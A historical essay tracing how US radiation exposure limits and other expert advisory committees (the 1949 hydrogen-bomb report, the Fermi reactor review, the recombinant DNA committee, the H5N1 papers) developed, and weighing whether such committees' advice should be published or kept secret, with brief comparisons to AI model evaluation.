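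Many young women at the time were swallowing radium because they painted luminous watch dials with radium paint and pointed their brushes with their lips. Some developed severe anaemia or decay of the jaw. When five of them sued the U.S. Radium Corporation in 1927, Elizabeth Hughes, a former member of the Radium Section, tested their breath for radon, the radioactive gas that radium gives off. She used an electroscope, an instrument that loses its electric charge faster in the presence of radiation, and it discharged at least twice as fast as normal. She could not reliably say how much radium the women had in their bodies, and the company's lawyer concentrated on this in cross-examination. The company's experts had examined the women a few days before the hearing and reported no contamination. Seven months later another team, including two of the same experts, found all five women radioactive.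 By then the company had settled without admitting liability.

British doctors had organised several years earlier. *X-Ray and Radium Protection Committee* (1921), a short notice, reports that the committee first met in London on 18 May 1921. Five medical and scientific bodies and the National Physical Laboratory nominated its members, and a physician, Sir Humphry Rolleston, chaired it. The members planned to publish advice on protecting workers, collect data and act "in a consultative and, possibly, advisory capacity". The laboratory had a smaller role than in the aeronautics committee of 1909, which existed largely to direct the laboratory's experiments. But the laboratory could measure radiation, and it began a national inspection programme the same year. According to the National Academies' *Radiation in Medicine* (1996), the Bureau followed this model in 1927 by offering voluntary inspection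 and calibration of radiation equipment.

### From the roentgen to a five-cent handbook

The unit, the roentgen, came from a commission set up by the first international congress of radiologists, held in London in 1925. The commission introduced it in 1928 (Taylor, 1958, *History of the International Commission on Radiological Units and Measurements (ICRU)*). X-rays knock electrons off the atoms in air, and an instrument can measure the resulting charge. One roentgen (r) was the amount of X-rays that would produce one electrostatic unit of charge in a cubic centimetre of air under standard conditions. The roentgen did not measure harm to a person, but it had the advantage that air, unlike skin, is the same in every laboratory.

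The national laboratories then had to turn this definition into working instruments. Radiologists in several countries had asked them for help in what Taylor called "almost an act of desperation", because they feared having to give up X-rays if they could not control them. The Radiological Society of North America had been pressing the Bureau since about 1925. According to *Lauriston Taylor* (Dimitrokali and Rentetzi, 2025), the Bureau hired Taylor in 1927, aged 25, on a yearly contract, the head of the X-ray programme left within a week, and the laboratory was poorly equipped for measuring doses.

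By June 1931 Taylor and Walter Binks, a physicist at the National Physical Laboratory, were comparing the American and British X-ray standards there for the first time. If the two countries' roentgens had differed, the same limit would have allowed different doses in London and Washington. Once the Bureau had a reliable standard, hospitals and manufacturers could check their own instruments against it. Testers of AI models cannot yet compare standards in this way because they have no agreed unit of capability.

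The radiologists' 1928 congress in Stockholm also created an international protection committee, which became the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). It asked each country to coordinate its own efforts, and Taylor, the American representative, organised a committee in the United States. According to Physics Today's *Lauriston Sale Taylor*, he succeeded William Coolidge as chairman in 1929, but Dimitrokali and Rentetzi say he was chairman from the start. Coolidge worked for General Electric, which made X-ray tubes, so the first chairman may have come from the industry the committee advised.

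The Bureau was a convenient base for the committee. Elaine Hallmark, whom Dimitrokali and Rentetzi quote, points out that it had the only American laboratory focused mainly on radiation standards. It also had no political or economic ties to the professional societies, which might have resisted taking advice from one another.

According to the National Bureau of Standards' *X-Ray Protection* (1936), each of the two radiological societies appointed a physicist and a radiologist to the committee, the equipment manufacturers elected two members, and the American Medical Association appointed one. Taylor was the eighth member. Nobody specifically represented patients or the technicians and nurses who worked beside the machines. The committee was to prepare a single set of safety recommendations. Its members did not expect it to last, and they recommended that the Bureau make any later changes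 after consulting suitable committees.

The committee had published its first X-ray handbook through the Bureau in 1931. The 1936 edition cost five cents and had Briggs's name on the title page. Much of it covered how to build an X-ray room. The walls needed the equivalent of 1 millimetre of lead for machines of up to 75,000 volts, 5 millimetres at 225,000 and 34 millimetres at 600,000. A builder could follow these instructions without measuring any radiation.

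The committee admitted that it lacked exact information about machines above 225,000 volts, and for these it relied more on a "tolerance dose". Hospitals were to test each new installation with an instrument and make sure that no operator could receive more than 0.1 roentgen a day. The committee called this figure "provisional" and advised "generous safety factors". It also asked anyone with experimental knowledge of protection at these voltages to share it.

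The committee's limit can be traced to a 1924 proposal by Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist in New York, that an X-ray operator should receive in a month no more than a hundredth of the dose that reddens skin. If that dose is about 600 roentgens, the monthly limit is 6 roentgens and the daily limit is 0.2, which the international committee recommended in 1934. The American committee chose half that, 0.1 roentgens a day. *Classification of radiation effects for dose limitation purposes* explains that the idea of a tolerance dose depended on there being a threshold below which a worker would never suffer injury.

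### How advice became a rule

The committee wrote "shall" for the requirements it considered necessary and "should" for the rest. Readers were free to ignore both, but they had several reasons to comply. Radiologists' societies had chosen half of the committee's members, manufacturers had taken part too, and the Bureau itself sold no X-ray machines. In its handbook, the committee also told manufacturers to mark every protective material with its equivalent thickness of lead, which allowed hospitals to compare products.

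The committee also published its advice alongside rules that insurers already supported. Much of the X-ray film of the period was nitrocellulose, which burns fiercely and gives off dangerous fumes. About a quarter of the 1936 handbook consisted of rules for storing film from the National Board of Fire Underwriters. A hospital that wanted fire insurance probably had some reason to keep the handbook, which also contained the radiation limits.

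When states began to write radiation codes, most used the committee's recommendations. Members encouraged this in 1955 with a report on regulating radiation exposure by legislation. NIST estimates that the committee and its successors have distributed 1.8 million copies of their handbooks and formal reports since 1931.

Turning the committee's advice into law caused some difficulties. For most diagnostic X-rays, the committee recommended filtering the beam with the equivalent of at least 2 millimetres of aluminium. This was good advice in general, but X-rays of the breast needed much less filtration. A radiologist could depart from the recommendation in such a case, but a state that made it law had to write an exception into its code.

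### A tenth of a microgram of radium

A limit for radium inside the body took longer, because researchers first had to learn to measure tiny amounts of it in living people. The Public Health Service examined hundreds of radium workers in 1929 and 1930, using an electroscope to detect gamma rays from their bodies. The highest reading was 11.3 micrograms among people who had started work before 1927, and 3.5 micrograms among those who had started later, when employers discouraged pointing brushes with the lips. According to Coursey, each measurement had a probable error of about 0.3 microgram. The method could identify heavily contaminated workers, but it was too imprecise to enforce a limit of 0.1 microgram.

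Robley Evans, who began studying radium poisoning as a graduate student, solved much of this problem during the 1930s. He found more accurate ways to measure small amounts of radon in breath. He also built the first whole-body counter for gamma rays, which let him work out how the radon a person exhaled related to the radium left in the body.

By 1941 the navy was pressing the Bureau for guidance on luminous paint. Leon Curtiss, the head of the Bureau's radioactivity section, chaired a new advisory committee. Its members included Evans and Harrison Martland, the New Jersey medical examiner who had diagnosed radium poisoning in the dial painters. Another member, Frederick Flinn, had examined the five women for the company in 1928 and reported no contamination. The navy, the Department of Labor and the radium industry also had representatives on the committee.

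This committee set the limit at 0.1 microgram of radium in the body. Doctors had found nearly 500 times as much, 48.4 micrograms, in the body of Amelia Maggia, a dial painter who died in 1922. The nine members had Evans's measurements to guide them, but they chose the figure by looking for an amount that would leave them perfectly comfortable if their own wives and daughters were the subjects. All of them accepted 0.1 microgram, and they left this reasoning out of the published handbook.

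It was a humane test, and the committee could hardly have avoided some judgement of this kind. But nine men had decided how much risk was acceptable, and a dial painter reading the handbook could not have known that. She would have taken 0.1 microgram for a purely scientific result, and she could not have asked the men to choose a lower number.

Coursey notes that the dial painters' measurements also helped scientists set standards for plutonium during the wartime bomb project. Plutonium was so new that there were no injured workers to study, but radium was a reasonable starting point because both metals settle in bone and emit alpha particles. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, against 1,600 for radium-226, and is only about a sixteenth as radioactive by weight, so a limit based on radioactivity alone would allow a larger weight of it. Scientists also needed animal experiments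 to correct for other differences, because the two metals lodge in different parts of the bone and some of radium's radioactive products escape in the breath.

### Three limits on one scale

The committee lowered its main limit for workers twice between 1936 and 1957, changing the unit and the time period. The newer units were the rad, which measures the energy tissue absorbs, and the rem, which also accounts for the greater damage done by some kinds of radiation. For X-rays, one roentgen, one rad and one rem are similar enough for a rough comparison.

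| Year agreed or published | Limit for workers | Approximate yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 1936 | 0.1 roentgen a day | 30 (300 working days) |
| 1949 | 0.3 rem a week | 15 (50 working weeks) |
| 1957 | 5 rem a year | 5 |

With a five-day week, the first total would be 25. The 1934 international limit comes to 50 or 60 on the same scale, depending on the number of working days.

The committee first cut the radiation limit, by half, because geneticists had evidence that radiation could cause inherited mutations with no safe threshold, and because the new atomic industry would expose many more people. It was not responding to injuries found among workers. Scientists on the bomb project had probably done more radiation experiments in two or three years than others had in the previous two or three decades, according to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, an army training text. Their results broadly supported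 the pre-war limit. The committee also began to speak of a "permissible dose", one with a negligible chance of serious injury. It agreed on these changes in 1949 but did not publish the report until 1954.

In 1956, as fallout from nuclear tests was making radiation a political issue, geneticists on a National Academy of Sciences panel warned that any dose to the reproductive organs could cause mutations. The number of people exposed therefore mattered as well as the dose to each person. The next year the committee reduced the limit for workers by two-thirds and recommended a limit of 0.5 rem a year for individual members of the public, a tenth of the workers' limit. *Permissible Dose*, by J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, traces the changing limits to political controversy as well as scientific research.

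In 1959 a special group of the committee's members went further and proposed to assume that harm was proportional to dose, however small the dose, because they had too little evidence to say what low doses did. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 rem caused cancer in 10 people in 1,000. Under this assumption, 1 rem would cause it in one person in 10,000. That would be almost impossible to detect in a group of workers, but it would mean 20,000 cases if everyone in a population of 200 million received that dose.

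If this assumption is correct, no limit can be completely safe. The group accepted this and called any permissible level "essentially arbitrary". It advised keeping doses as far below the limit as practicable and exposing the public to extra radiation only where people could expect some benefit. It also suggested basing the public's limit on natural background radiation, since nobody could calculate the risks and benefits accurately.

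### The Atomic Energy Commission and the move out of the Bureau

The remaining members of the pre-war committee met again in 1946. They took in more organisations, set up seven subcommittees and renamed the group the National Committee on Radiation Protection. A membership list in a Bureau handbook includes two people from the Bureau, Taylor and Curtiss, and three from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the bomb project. The AEC had its own advisers on reactor safety, but it relied on the national committee for general radiation limits.

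The AEC also controlled much of the evidence that the committee needed, some of it secret. The AEC scientists appointed to the committee knew the results, but members without access to secret data would have had to take some of their conclusions on trust. The main committee approved every subcommittee report before publication, so the AEC's representatives could object to a limit before it applied to their own plants. The equipment manufacturers, who still had two seats, had conflicts of interest too. The committee probably could not have written useful limits for atomic plants without the AEC's help, but this made it less independent of the agency than its formal status suggested.

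Congress began to take an interest in 1957, when its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy opened a series of hearings. The hearings established that the federal government's radiation standards came entirely from Taylor's committee and the ICRP. Taylor recalled this in a 1972 statement to the AEC, filed with his letter on its *Proposed Rule Making* (1971). He said it seemed anomalous for the government to operate under standards it did not control.

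The Federal Radiation Council, created in 1959, was supposed to correct this. It spent nearly a year studying the subject with outside experts and then adopted basic standards that hardly differed from the committee's. The government now had its own body to accept or reject them, but the scientific work behind them still came largely from the same small group of people.

In 1962 the Bureau moved Taylor to a new post so that he could redefine his committee's role, according to *Recollections on Sixty Years of NBS Ionizing Radiation Programs*. In 1964 Congress chartered the committee as the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a private body, and Taylor retired from the Bureau to lead it. The charter gave the council some official standing but did not put it under congressional supervision. The council moved out of the Bureau into its own offices, though Bureau physicists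 continued to help with its reports.

### The critics and Taylor's replies

From the late 1960s critics accused the council and the ICRP of putting the nuclear industry first. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi report that some saw a "nuclear energy lobby" at work and considered Taylor "the leading hat wearer of them all". He served on at least 75 committees. From 1953 to 1969 he chaired both the American protection body and the international commission on units, and he was also a member of the ICRP. He appeared as an expert witness for the US Department of Justice and criticised claims that small doses had injured people. Some of the same people had helped to write both the American and international limits, so the agreement between the two was weaker evidence that they were sound than it appeared.

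Critics also complained that the members were self-selected and worked in private. The professions and companies that used radiation had chosen most of the pre-war committee. It published its conclusions but not its discussions, so readers could miss details such as the wives-and-daughters test of 1941. Taylor usually answered such criticism by appealing to the scientists' integrity. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi find this inadequate because setting a limit involves social and political questions that honest scientists cannot answer from data alone.

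Taylor did not really dispute that last point. He told the AEC that members constantly had moral, economic and political questions in mind, but that they had no way to weigh a political consideration against a medical one except "informed judgment". He gave the example of early radium workers. The committee had allowed them large doses to the hands because their work was important and hard to do otherwise, and it tightened the rule once better equipment was available. His account is a fair description of how such decisions get made, but it does not explain why physicists and radiologists should make them without the workers.

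Taylor's dispute with the AEC was about a proposal to design nuclear power plants to add no more than 5 millirem (0.005 rem) to a person's annual dose. This was a hundredth of the council's limit for an individual member of the public and about a twentieth of natural background radiation. Taylor agreed that it was a reasonable goal, but he expected it to become a "rigid, magic number", under which 4.99 would be good and 5.01 bad. The council had recommended keeping doses as low as practicable so that people could use judgement in each case, and he thought the AEC would destroy this flexibility by writing the number into a regulation.

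Taylor had a point, because some plants could meet the target more easily than others and a regulation usually has to treat them alike. His objection would have been more persuasive if the committee's own numbers had not become fixed rules in the same way. He also relied heavily on the lack of identified injuries among people exposed within the limits, even when the limits were six times higher. But in the same statement, he said the effects of very low doses would be undetectable in a sample smaller than the whole US population. The lack of identified injuries was therefore good evidence against a large risk to workers, but it could not show that a small dose would be safe for millions of people.

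## Should the committee's advice be secret?

The radiation committee published its limits but kept its discussions private. Other American committees have worked in complete secrecy or in public, and people have argued since the 1940s about which is better. Those who favour secrecy say experts are more candid in private. Their opponents say officials can ignore unpublished advice without consequence. The question has come up again with the recent halt in published US evaluations of AI models.

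Four earlier committees advised on the hydrogen bomb, nuclear reactors, genetic engineering and influenza research without the support of a standards laboratory. Their records mostly support publishing a committee's conclusions. Publication made advice harder to ignore, though officials could still reject it, and there is little sign that it made experts much less frank. Secrecy is easier to defend for discussions before a committee reaches its conclusions, and for technical details that would help someone do harm.

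### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

When Congress created the AEC in 1946, it also set up a General Advisory Committee of nine civilians, appointed by the president, to advise the commissioners on scientific and technical matters. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired it. The members included Conant, Fermi and two engineers from industry.

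After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commissioners asked the committee whether the United States should begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, or "super", which would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs. Eight of the nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the AEC's own intelligence staff, and then sent a secret report to the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal. None of the committee's members was willing to endorse the all-out effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

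The proposed bomb would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. The members thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years, although nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding one. Deuterium was cheap, and once the designers had learned to ignite it, they could make the bomb more powerful by adding more, limited only by the size of the aircraft or ship that carried it.

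The members objected mainly that the weapon would destroy hundreds of square miles at a time, so in practice it could only be used on whole populations. They all hoped that nobody would develop it but disagreed about whether the United States should give it up unconditionally. They set out their separate views in two annexes.

Oppenheimer, Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced" and might become a weapon of genocide. If the Soviet Union used one, they argued, the existing American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex, which condemned the bomb even more harshly, as "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone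 who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The commissioners normally decided for themselves whether to develop a new weapon, after consulting the Department of Defense. This time they passed the question, whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, to President Truman and attached the committee's advice, according to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) report in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* (1949). The committee reviewed the matter again in December, and no member wanted to change his view. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. His short statement did not mention that the government's scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme.

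The first American test followed in 1952 and a Soviet one in 1955, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. Oppenheimer had changed his mind by then. Edward Teller's work in 1951 had shown that the bomb could be built, and Oppenheimer thought the Soviets would inevitably build one. The government did not declassify most of the 1949 report until 1974.

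We cannot tell whether publication would have changed Truman's decision. He had just learned that the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, and many voters would probably have supported him. But the public had no chance to weigh the committee's argument or question its weaker points. For instance, the majority had written that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade, but the Soviets had it in about six years.

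### A reactor near Detroit

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had a narrower job. It grew out of a committee that the AEC set up in 1947 to examine the hazards of the government's reactors. According to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, an account of early nuclear regulation, the first committee kept people at a safe distance by requiring a clear area around each reactor. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, so a 10,000-kilowatt reactor needed one mile. By the mid-1950s companies wanted to build much larger reactors close to the cities that would buy the electricity, so the committee had to judge each proposal separately. Its members were experts from universities and industry who served part-time. They had no laboratory of their own, so they depended on experiments by the AEC and the companies.

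In January 1956 a group led by Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor named after Enrico Fermi on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, which would produce electricity while turning uranium-238 into plutonium fuel. It would have no moderator to slow its neutrons, and its coolant would be liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The only American reactor that had tested the idea was far smaller, and part of its core had melted during an experiment in November 1955. Under some conditions its chain reaction sped up as the reactor got hotter, and nobody was sure why.

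The committee met on 3 June 1956, and three days later its chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the AEC's general manager. The members had found nothing to show that the reactor would be unsafe, but they had too little information to assure him that it could run at that site "without public hazard". They doubted that the AEC, without expanding its research, would have the necessary data by the time the company wanted to start the reactor. They also wanted the AEC to turn its next experimental breeder into a true prototype if the other tests were not convincing.

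The public learned of the letter by accident. On 28 June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the committee's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee. He mainly wanted to show that the AEC needed more money for research, but he was also worried about safety. He told Senator Clinton Anderson about the letter that same day.

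Anderson chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed". He asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request to keep it confidential, and his staff sent it back. The governor of Michigan also asked for a copy, and the AEC refused.

On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one to permit construction, with Murray against. Murray asked them to tell the press that the vote was split, but the others decided not to. They stressed that the permit was conditional and that the reactor could not run until the company had resolved the safety problems. But once the company had spent tens of millions of dollars on a reactor, the AEC would find it harder to tell the company that the reactor was in the wrong place.

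The commissioners took some account of the committee's advice. After the letter, the company amended its application and promised many of the tests the members wanted, and the AEC planned to expand its own research. A week after the vote, McCullough told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution".

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, and at the end of August three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo petitioned to have the permit suspended. The AEC released the letter on 9 October, two months after the permit took effect.

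The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did eventually accept the reactor. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1962) concluded that the reactor could run at up to one megawatt of heat, a two-hundredth of the planned full power, without undue hazard to the public. In October 1966, after the operators had raised the power, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard physicist who had led the committee's detailed review, had wanted a prototype because, he wrote in 1956, new reactors always produced surprises, and many of these came from "apparently trivial" details.

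### The law of 1957

Anderson decided that the reactor committee's reports should be public. In March 1957 he introduced a bill that would have given the committee a basis in law and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor and to publish its conclusions. The bill would also have required the AEC to hold a public hearing on each application.

The commissioners disliked most of this, but they badly wanted another bill, which would limit the nuclear industry's liability and have the government pay up to $500 million in damages after a serious accident. General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a large reactor in Illinois unless it passed such a law. Anderson attached his proposals to the liability bill, and the AEC accepted the combined bill. Insurers and manufacturers supported his changes, partly because they thought the industry needed public confidence.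 President Eisenhower signed the law on 2 September 1957.

Under the new law the AEC appointed up to fifteen members for terms of four years. The committee could now publish its objections, but it still could not stop a reactor. Chet Holifield, a congressman from California, proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor after an adverse report. He said this would give the committee "some teeth", but the House overwhelmingly rejected the idea.

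The committee started work quickly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS 1957 Letter Reports* lists a letter to Strauss dated 16 September, two weeks after the law took effect. By mid-November the committee had written about four reactors, including one that belonged to the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics.

### How a reactor review works now

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975 and kept the committee. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, the committee advises on the hazards of proposed or existing reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. The commissioners appoint its members, who report directly to them and are independent of the agency's staff. Most meetings are open under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, and anyone may ask to speak.

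A review from the summer of 2026 shows the usual steps. The NRC's staff had drafted a large revision of the rules for licensing reactors and choosing their sites. Over six months, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards discussed parts of it with the staff in closed subcommittee sessions. The full committee took up the draft at its meeting on 8 and 9 July. On 24 July it sent the NRC's chairman a public letter, *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026).

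The members supported the revision in general but criticised several parts of it. The staff proposed to sort reactors into two groups by calculating the dose that a person at the edge of the site might receive if nothing limited an accident. The dividing line would be 25 rem, five times the yearly limit for workers that Taylor's committee set in 1957. The members pointed out that the staff had not made clear whether an applicant must consider a sudden surge in power during which the emergency shutdown fails. In some very small reactors, they wrote, such an accident could be much worse than a loss of cooling. They also thought the staff had worked so fast that parts of the new rules might contradict each other.

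The NRC can reject all of these comments, but anyone can compare the final rules with the letter and ask why a particular problem remains, which nobody in Detroit could do in August 1956.

The committee's role has shrunk recently. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on "unique, novel and noteworthy" issues. A House bill, Representative Diana Harshbarger's *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), would change the law itself. According to her office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, the committee would review a licence application only if the NRC decided that it should, leaving members more time for new designs.

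Making reviews optional is a sensible way to save time on the tenth copy of a familiar reactor, but it would also let the NRC avoid an embarrassing public letter by not asking for a review. Anderson's law had made the reviews compulsory, which probably mattered as much as making them public.

### Genetic engineering in the open

Biologists took a different approach in the 1970s. Some of the scientists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms worried that the results might be dangerous, and in 1974 they publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, responded by creating the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October that year. The National Organization for Rare Disorders' *NIH/Recombinant DNA Program* describes it as a forum for "open, public deliberation" on the science, ethics and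 law of the new techniques. Its early members were mostly scientists, but the NIH later added non-scientists, including specialists in law and ethics.

The committee's first large task was to help write safety guidelines, which the NIH published on 23 June 1976. The guidelines required more secure laboratories for experiments expected to be more dangerous, and prohibited some experiments altogether. The NIH was not a regulator and could not make the guidelines law, so it made them a condition of its grants. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH grants, which was a serious threat to any large medical school.

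This arrangement unexpectedly let the NIH change its guidelines much more easily than a regulator could change a regulation, and the NIH revised them many times. As scientists gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, the committee recommended looser rules, and whole classes of experiments eventually needed no special approval. The members discussed the changes in public, so critics could see the reasons for each one and object before it took effect.

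The NIH could enforce its guidelines only on those who took its money. A company that paid for its own research could legally ignore them, although many companies chose to follow them. Some local governments filled part of this gap. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, required every laboratory in the city to comply, regardless of who funded it. The city could copy the guidelines because they were public, much as the states had copied the radiation handbooks.

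From the 1980s the committee also reviewed plans to put new genes into patients. Researchers had to defend their proposals in public, and for some years they needed the committee's approval. In May 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, decided to end this requirement and abolish the committee, according to BioCentury's *NIH terminating the RAC* (1996). The committee survived, but it could only advise on gene therapy, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, decided whether a trial could go ahead.

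In 2018 the NIH proposed to stop the reviews too. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) argued against this on the grounds that scientists had founded the committee to earn public trust through openness and expert discussion. The NIH went ahead the next April, explaining in its official notice that researchers were reporting the same information to more than one body (NIH, 2019). It turned the committee into NExTRAC, which would consider emerging technologies more generally. At a later meeting, which NExTRAC's members learned would be their last, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya praised the committee's plan for involving the public in research, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

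The DNA committee is the best evidence that experts can do detailed technical work in public for decades. But the guidelines had force because of the NIH's grants, and openness alone would not have made a reluctant laboratory follow them. Public meetings also did not stop officials from ending the committee once they decided it was no longer needed.

### Two influenza papers

In the autumn of 2011, two NIH-funded groups submitted papers on the transmissibility of H5N1 avian influenza to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus University in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which had no power over the journals, whether the papers were safe to publish. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (2012) describes the board as an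 independent committee of experts that advises the NIH, the Department of Health and Human Services and other parts of the government.

In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the papers without the details that would let others repeat the work. According to *The NSABB Recommendations*, the members had heard from experts on influenza and public health, and judged that the possible harm from full publication outweighed the benefits. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* that the members worried about both bioterrorism and an accidental release. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it, and both journals held the papers.

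The authors then revised their papers, and the board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. The board's statement mentioned new evidence that knowing about the mutations could help public health and surveillance, but CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* notes that the board did not elaborate.

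The recommendations went to Collins and the health secretary, who would consult the rest of the government (NSABB, 2012). The secretary accepted them in April (NIH, *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*). *Nature*'s editor had already said that he was delighted and would publish as soon as he could (Scientific American, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). Both papers were published by the end of June.

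The board had therefore delayed publication by several months, though it had no legal power to do so, and then changed its mind. It is hard to judge whether the second decision was better. The papers had changed and there was new evidence, but outsiders could not see enough of it to know how much weight it deserved. They could at least see that a third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's methods.

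### Does secrecy make experts more candid?

AEC officials argued for secrecy while Anderson was pressing them to publish. Commissioner Willard Libby thought good people might refuse to serve on the reactor committee if their individual opinions were likely to become public. Harold Price, who ran the licensing division, expected members to write less candidly for the public. He also said outsiders would misunderstand a technical letter taken out of context.

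Price was probably right about misunderstandings. He admitted that he read the June 1956 letter quite differently after talking to the committee. But this is a reason to publish an explanation with the letter, as Commissioner Harold Vance suggested doing whenever the AEC approved a reactor that the committee had not recommended.

The committee's members were less worried than Price. In late 1956 McCullough telephoned them to ask whether the AEC should give Anderson's committee the reports it wanted. They agreed to release those reports, but most did not want such releases to become routine.

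The June letter also weakens the case for secrecy. The members wrote it in private, for a few officials, yet it left out much of what they thought. Brooks told the AEC two weeks later that it was a compromise. He was about 95 percent confident that the proposed experiments would provide the assurance the committee wanted, while some of his colleagues put the figure as low as 50 percent. Some wanted a prototype at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks wrote several more letters to explain these differences because the committee's joint letter had obscured them.

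By contrast, the 1949 report was extremely frank, with its talk of genocide and its two signed annexes. Secrecy may have helped the committee to be frank, but it did not protect Oppenheimer from the people he was advising. In December 1953 the AEC's general manager listed his opposition to the hydrogen bomb among the charges against him, and the AEC took away his security clearance the next year. Advisers may have more to fear from an angry agency, which can read their secret reports, than from the public.

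The committees that published their advice do not seem to have become timid. The biosecurity board announced a split vote on a controversial paper, and the reactor committee still tells the NRC where its rules are unclear. This evidence is incomplete, because we cannot see the criticisms that members decided not to write down.

Privacy is more reasonable for the discussions before a report. An undecided member may want to try out an argument and drop it an hour later, and a company may not want to show its design to competitors. The reactor committee now allows for this by holding closed subcommittee sessions and then issuing a public letter. The DNA committee managed with much less privacy, but its members were discussing research that universities would publish anyway.

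### Is unpublished advice free to ignore?

Truman faced no public criticism for rejecting the 1949 advice because hardly anyone knew about it. The AEC would probably have faced none in 1956 if Murray had kept quiet. It had already issued two permits for other power reactors by the same procedure without any public argument, although those reactors were of a more familiar type, so there was less to argue about.

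Even secret advice can have some influence on an official who will need the same experts again. Cisler's company had a reason to promise more tests because it could not expect to get an operating licence easily while the reactor committee had doubts. The president did not need Oppenheimer's committee to approve anything later. This may be one reason why the secret advice on the reactor led to some changes, while Oppenheimer's committee did not stop the bomb programme.

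Publishing the committee's advice helps mainly because it brings in outsiders with power of their own. In Detroit these were the unions, which could petition the AEC, and members of Congress, who could change the law. Similarly, in 2011 the journals could hold the influenza papers without a government order. If nobody outside the agency can do anything about a decision, officials may ignore public advice almost as easily as secret advice.

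Public advice can also be wrong, but people can then challenge it. If its advice had been public, Oppenheimer's committee could have been asked to defend its guess about the Soviet programme. The biosecurity board had to reconsider in public, and it changed its recommendation within four months. This was uncomfortable for the board, but a secret committee might have taken much longer to discover that it had missed something.

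### Publishing the judgement and withholding the method

A committee can publish some of its advice and keep the rest secret. Oppenheimer's committee suggested a compromise of this kind in the report that the government then kept secret for 25 years. The members wanted to declassify enough about the hydrogen bomb for the government to make a public statement. The government could say that the bomb would use deuterium, how much destruction it would cause, and that it had no known peaceful use. It should also explain that nobody could explore the idea fully without building and testing a bomb. It need not discuss how to ignite the deuterium, or the role the members expected tritium, another form of hydrogen, to play.

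This was a sensible division between what to publish and what to keep secret. To form an opinion about whether to build the bomb, citizens needed to know what it would do and what the government's advisers thought, but not how it worked. When the government released the report in 1974, it withheld only a few technical details, roughly as the committee had originally wanted.

The biosecurity board tried a similar compromise in December 2011, when it made its own recommendation public and asked the journals to leave out the methods. This was harder to carry out. Other researchers need a paper's methods to check its results, and some public health laboratories might also have needed the missing details. The government would have had to decide which people in many countries could see the details, and trust them to keep the information private. These problems did not arise in 1949, when the details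 already belonged to the government and everyone who knew them had a security clearance.

Under the compromise, the public also has to trust the committee when it says that a technology is dangerous but cannot say why. A second group of experts, with access to the secret material and no stake in the decision, could review the judgement and say publicly whether they agree. The committee can also publish its vote, any dissents, and a general description of what it has left out. In March 2012 the board published its vote but very little of the new evidence, which made its change of mind look more arbitrary than it may have been.

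Sometimes a committee's judgement reveals too much even without the evidence behind it. The American result on carbon in 1940 went unpublished, but if the Uranium Committee had announced that a graphite pile looked promising, German physicists would have learned most of what they needed to know.

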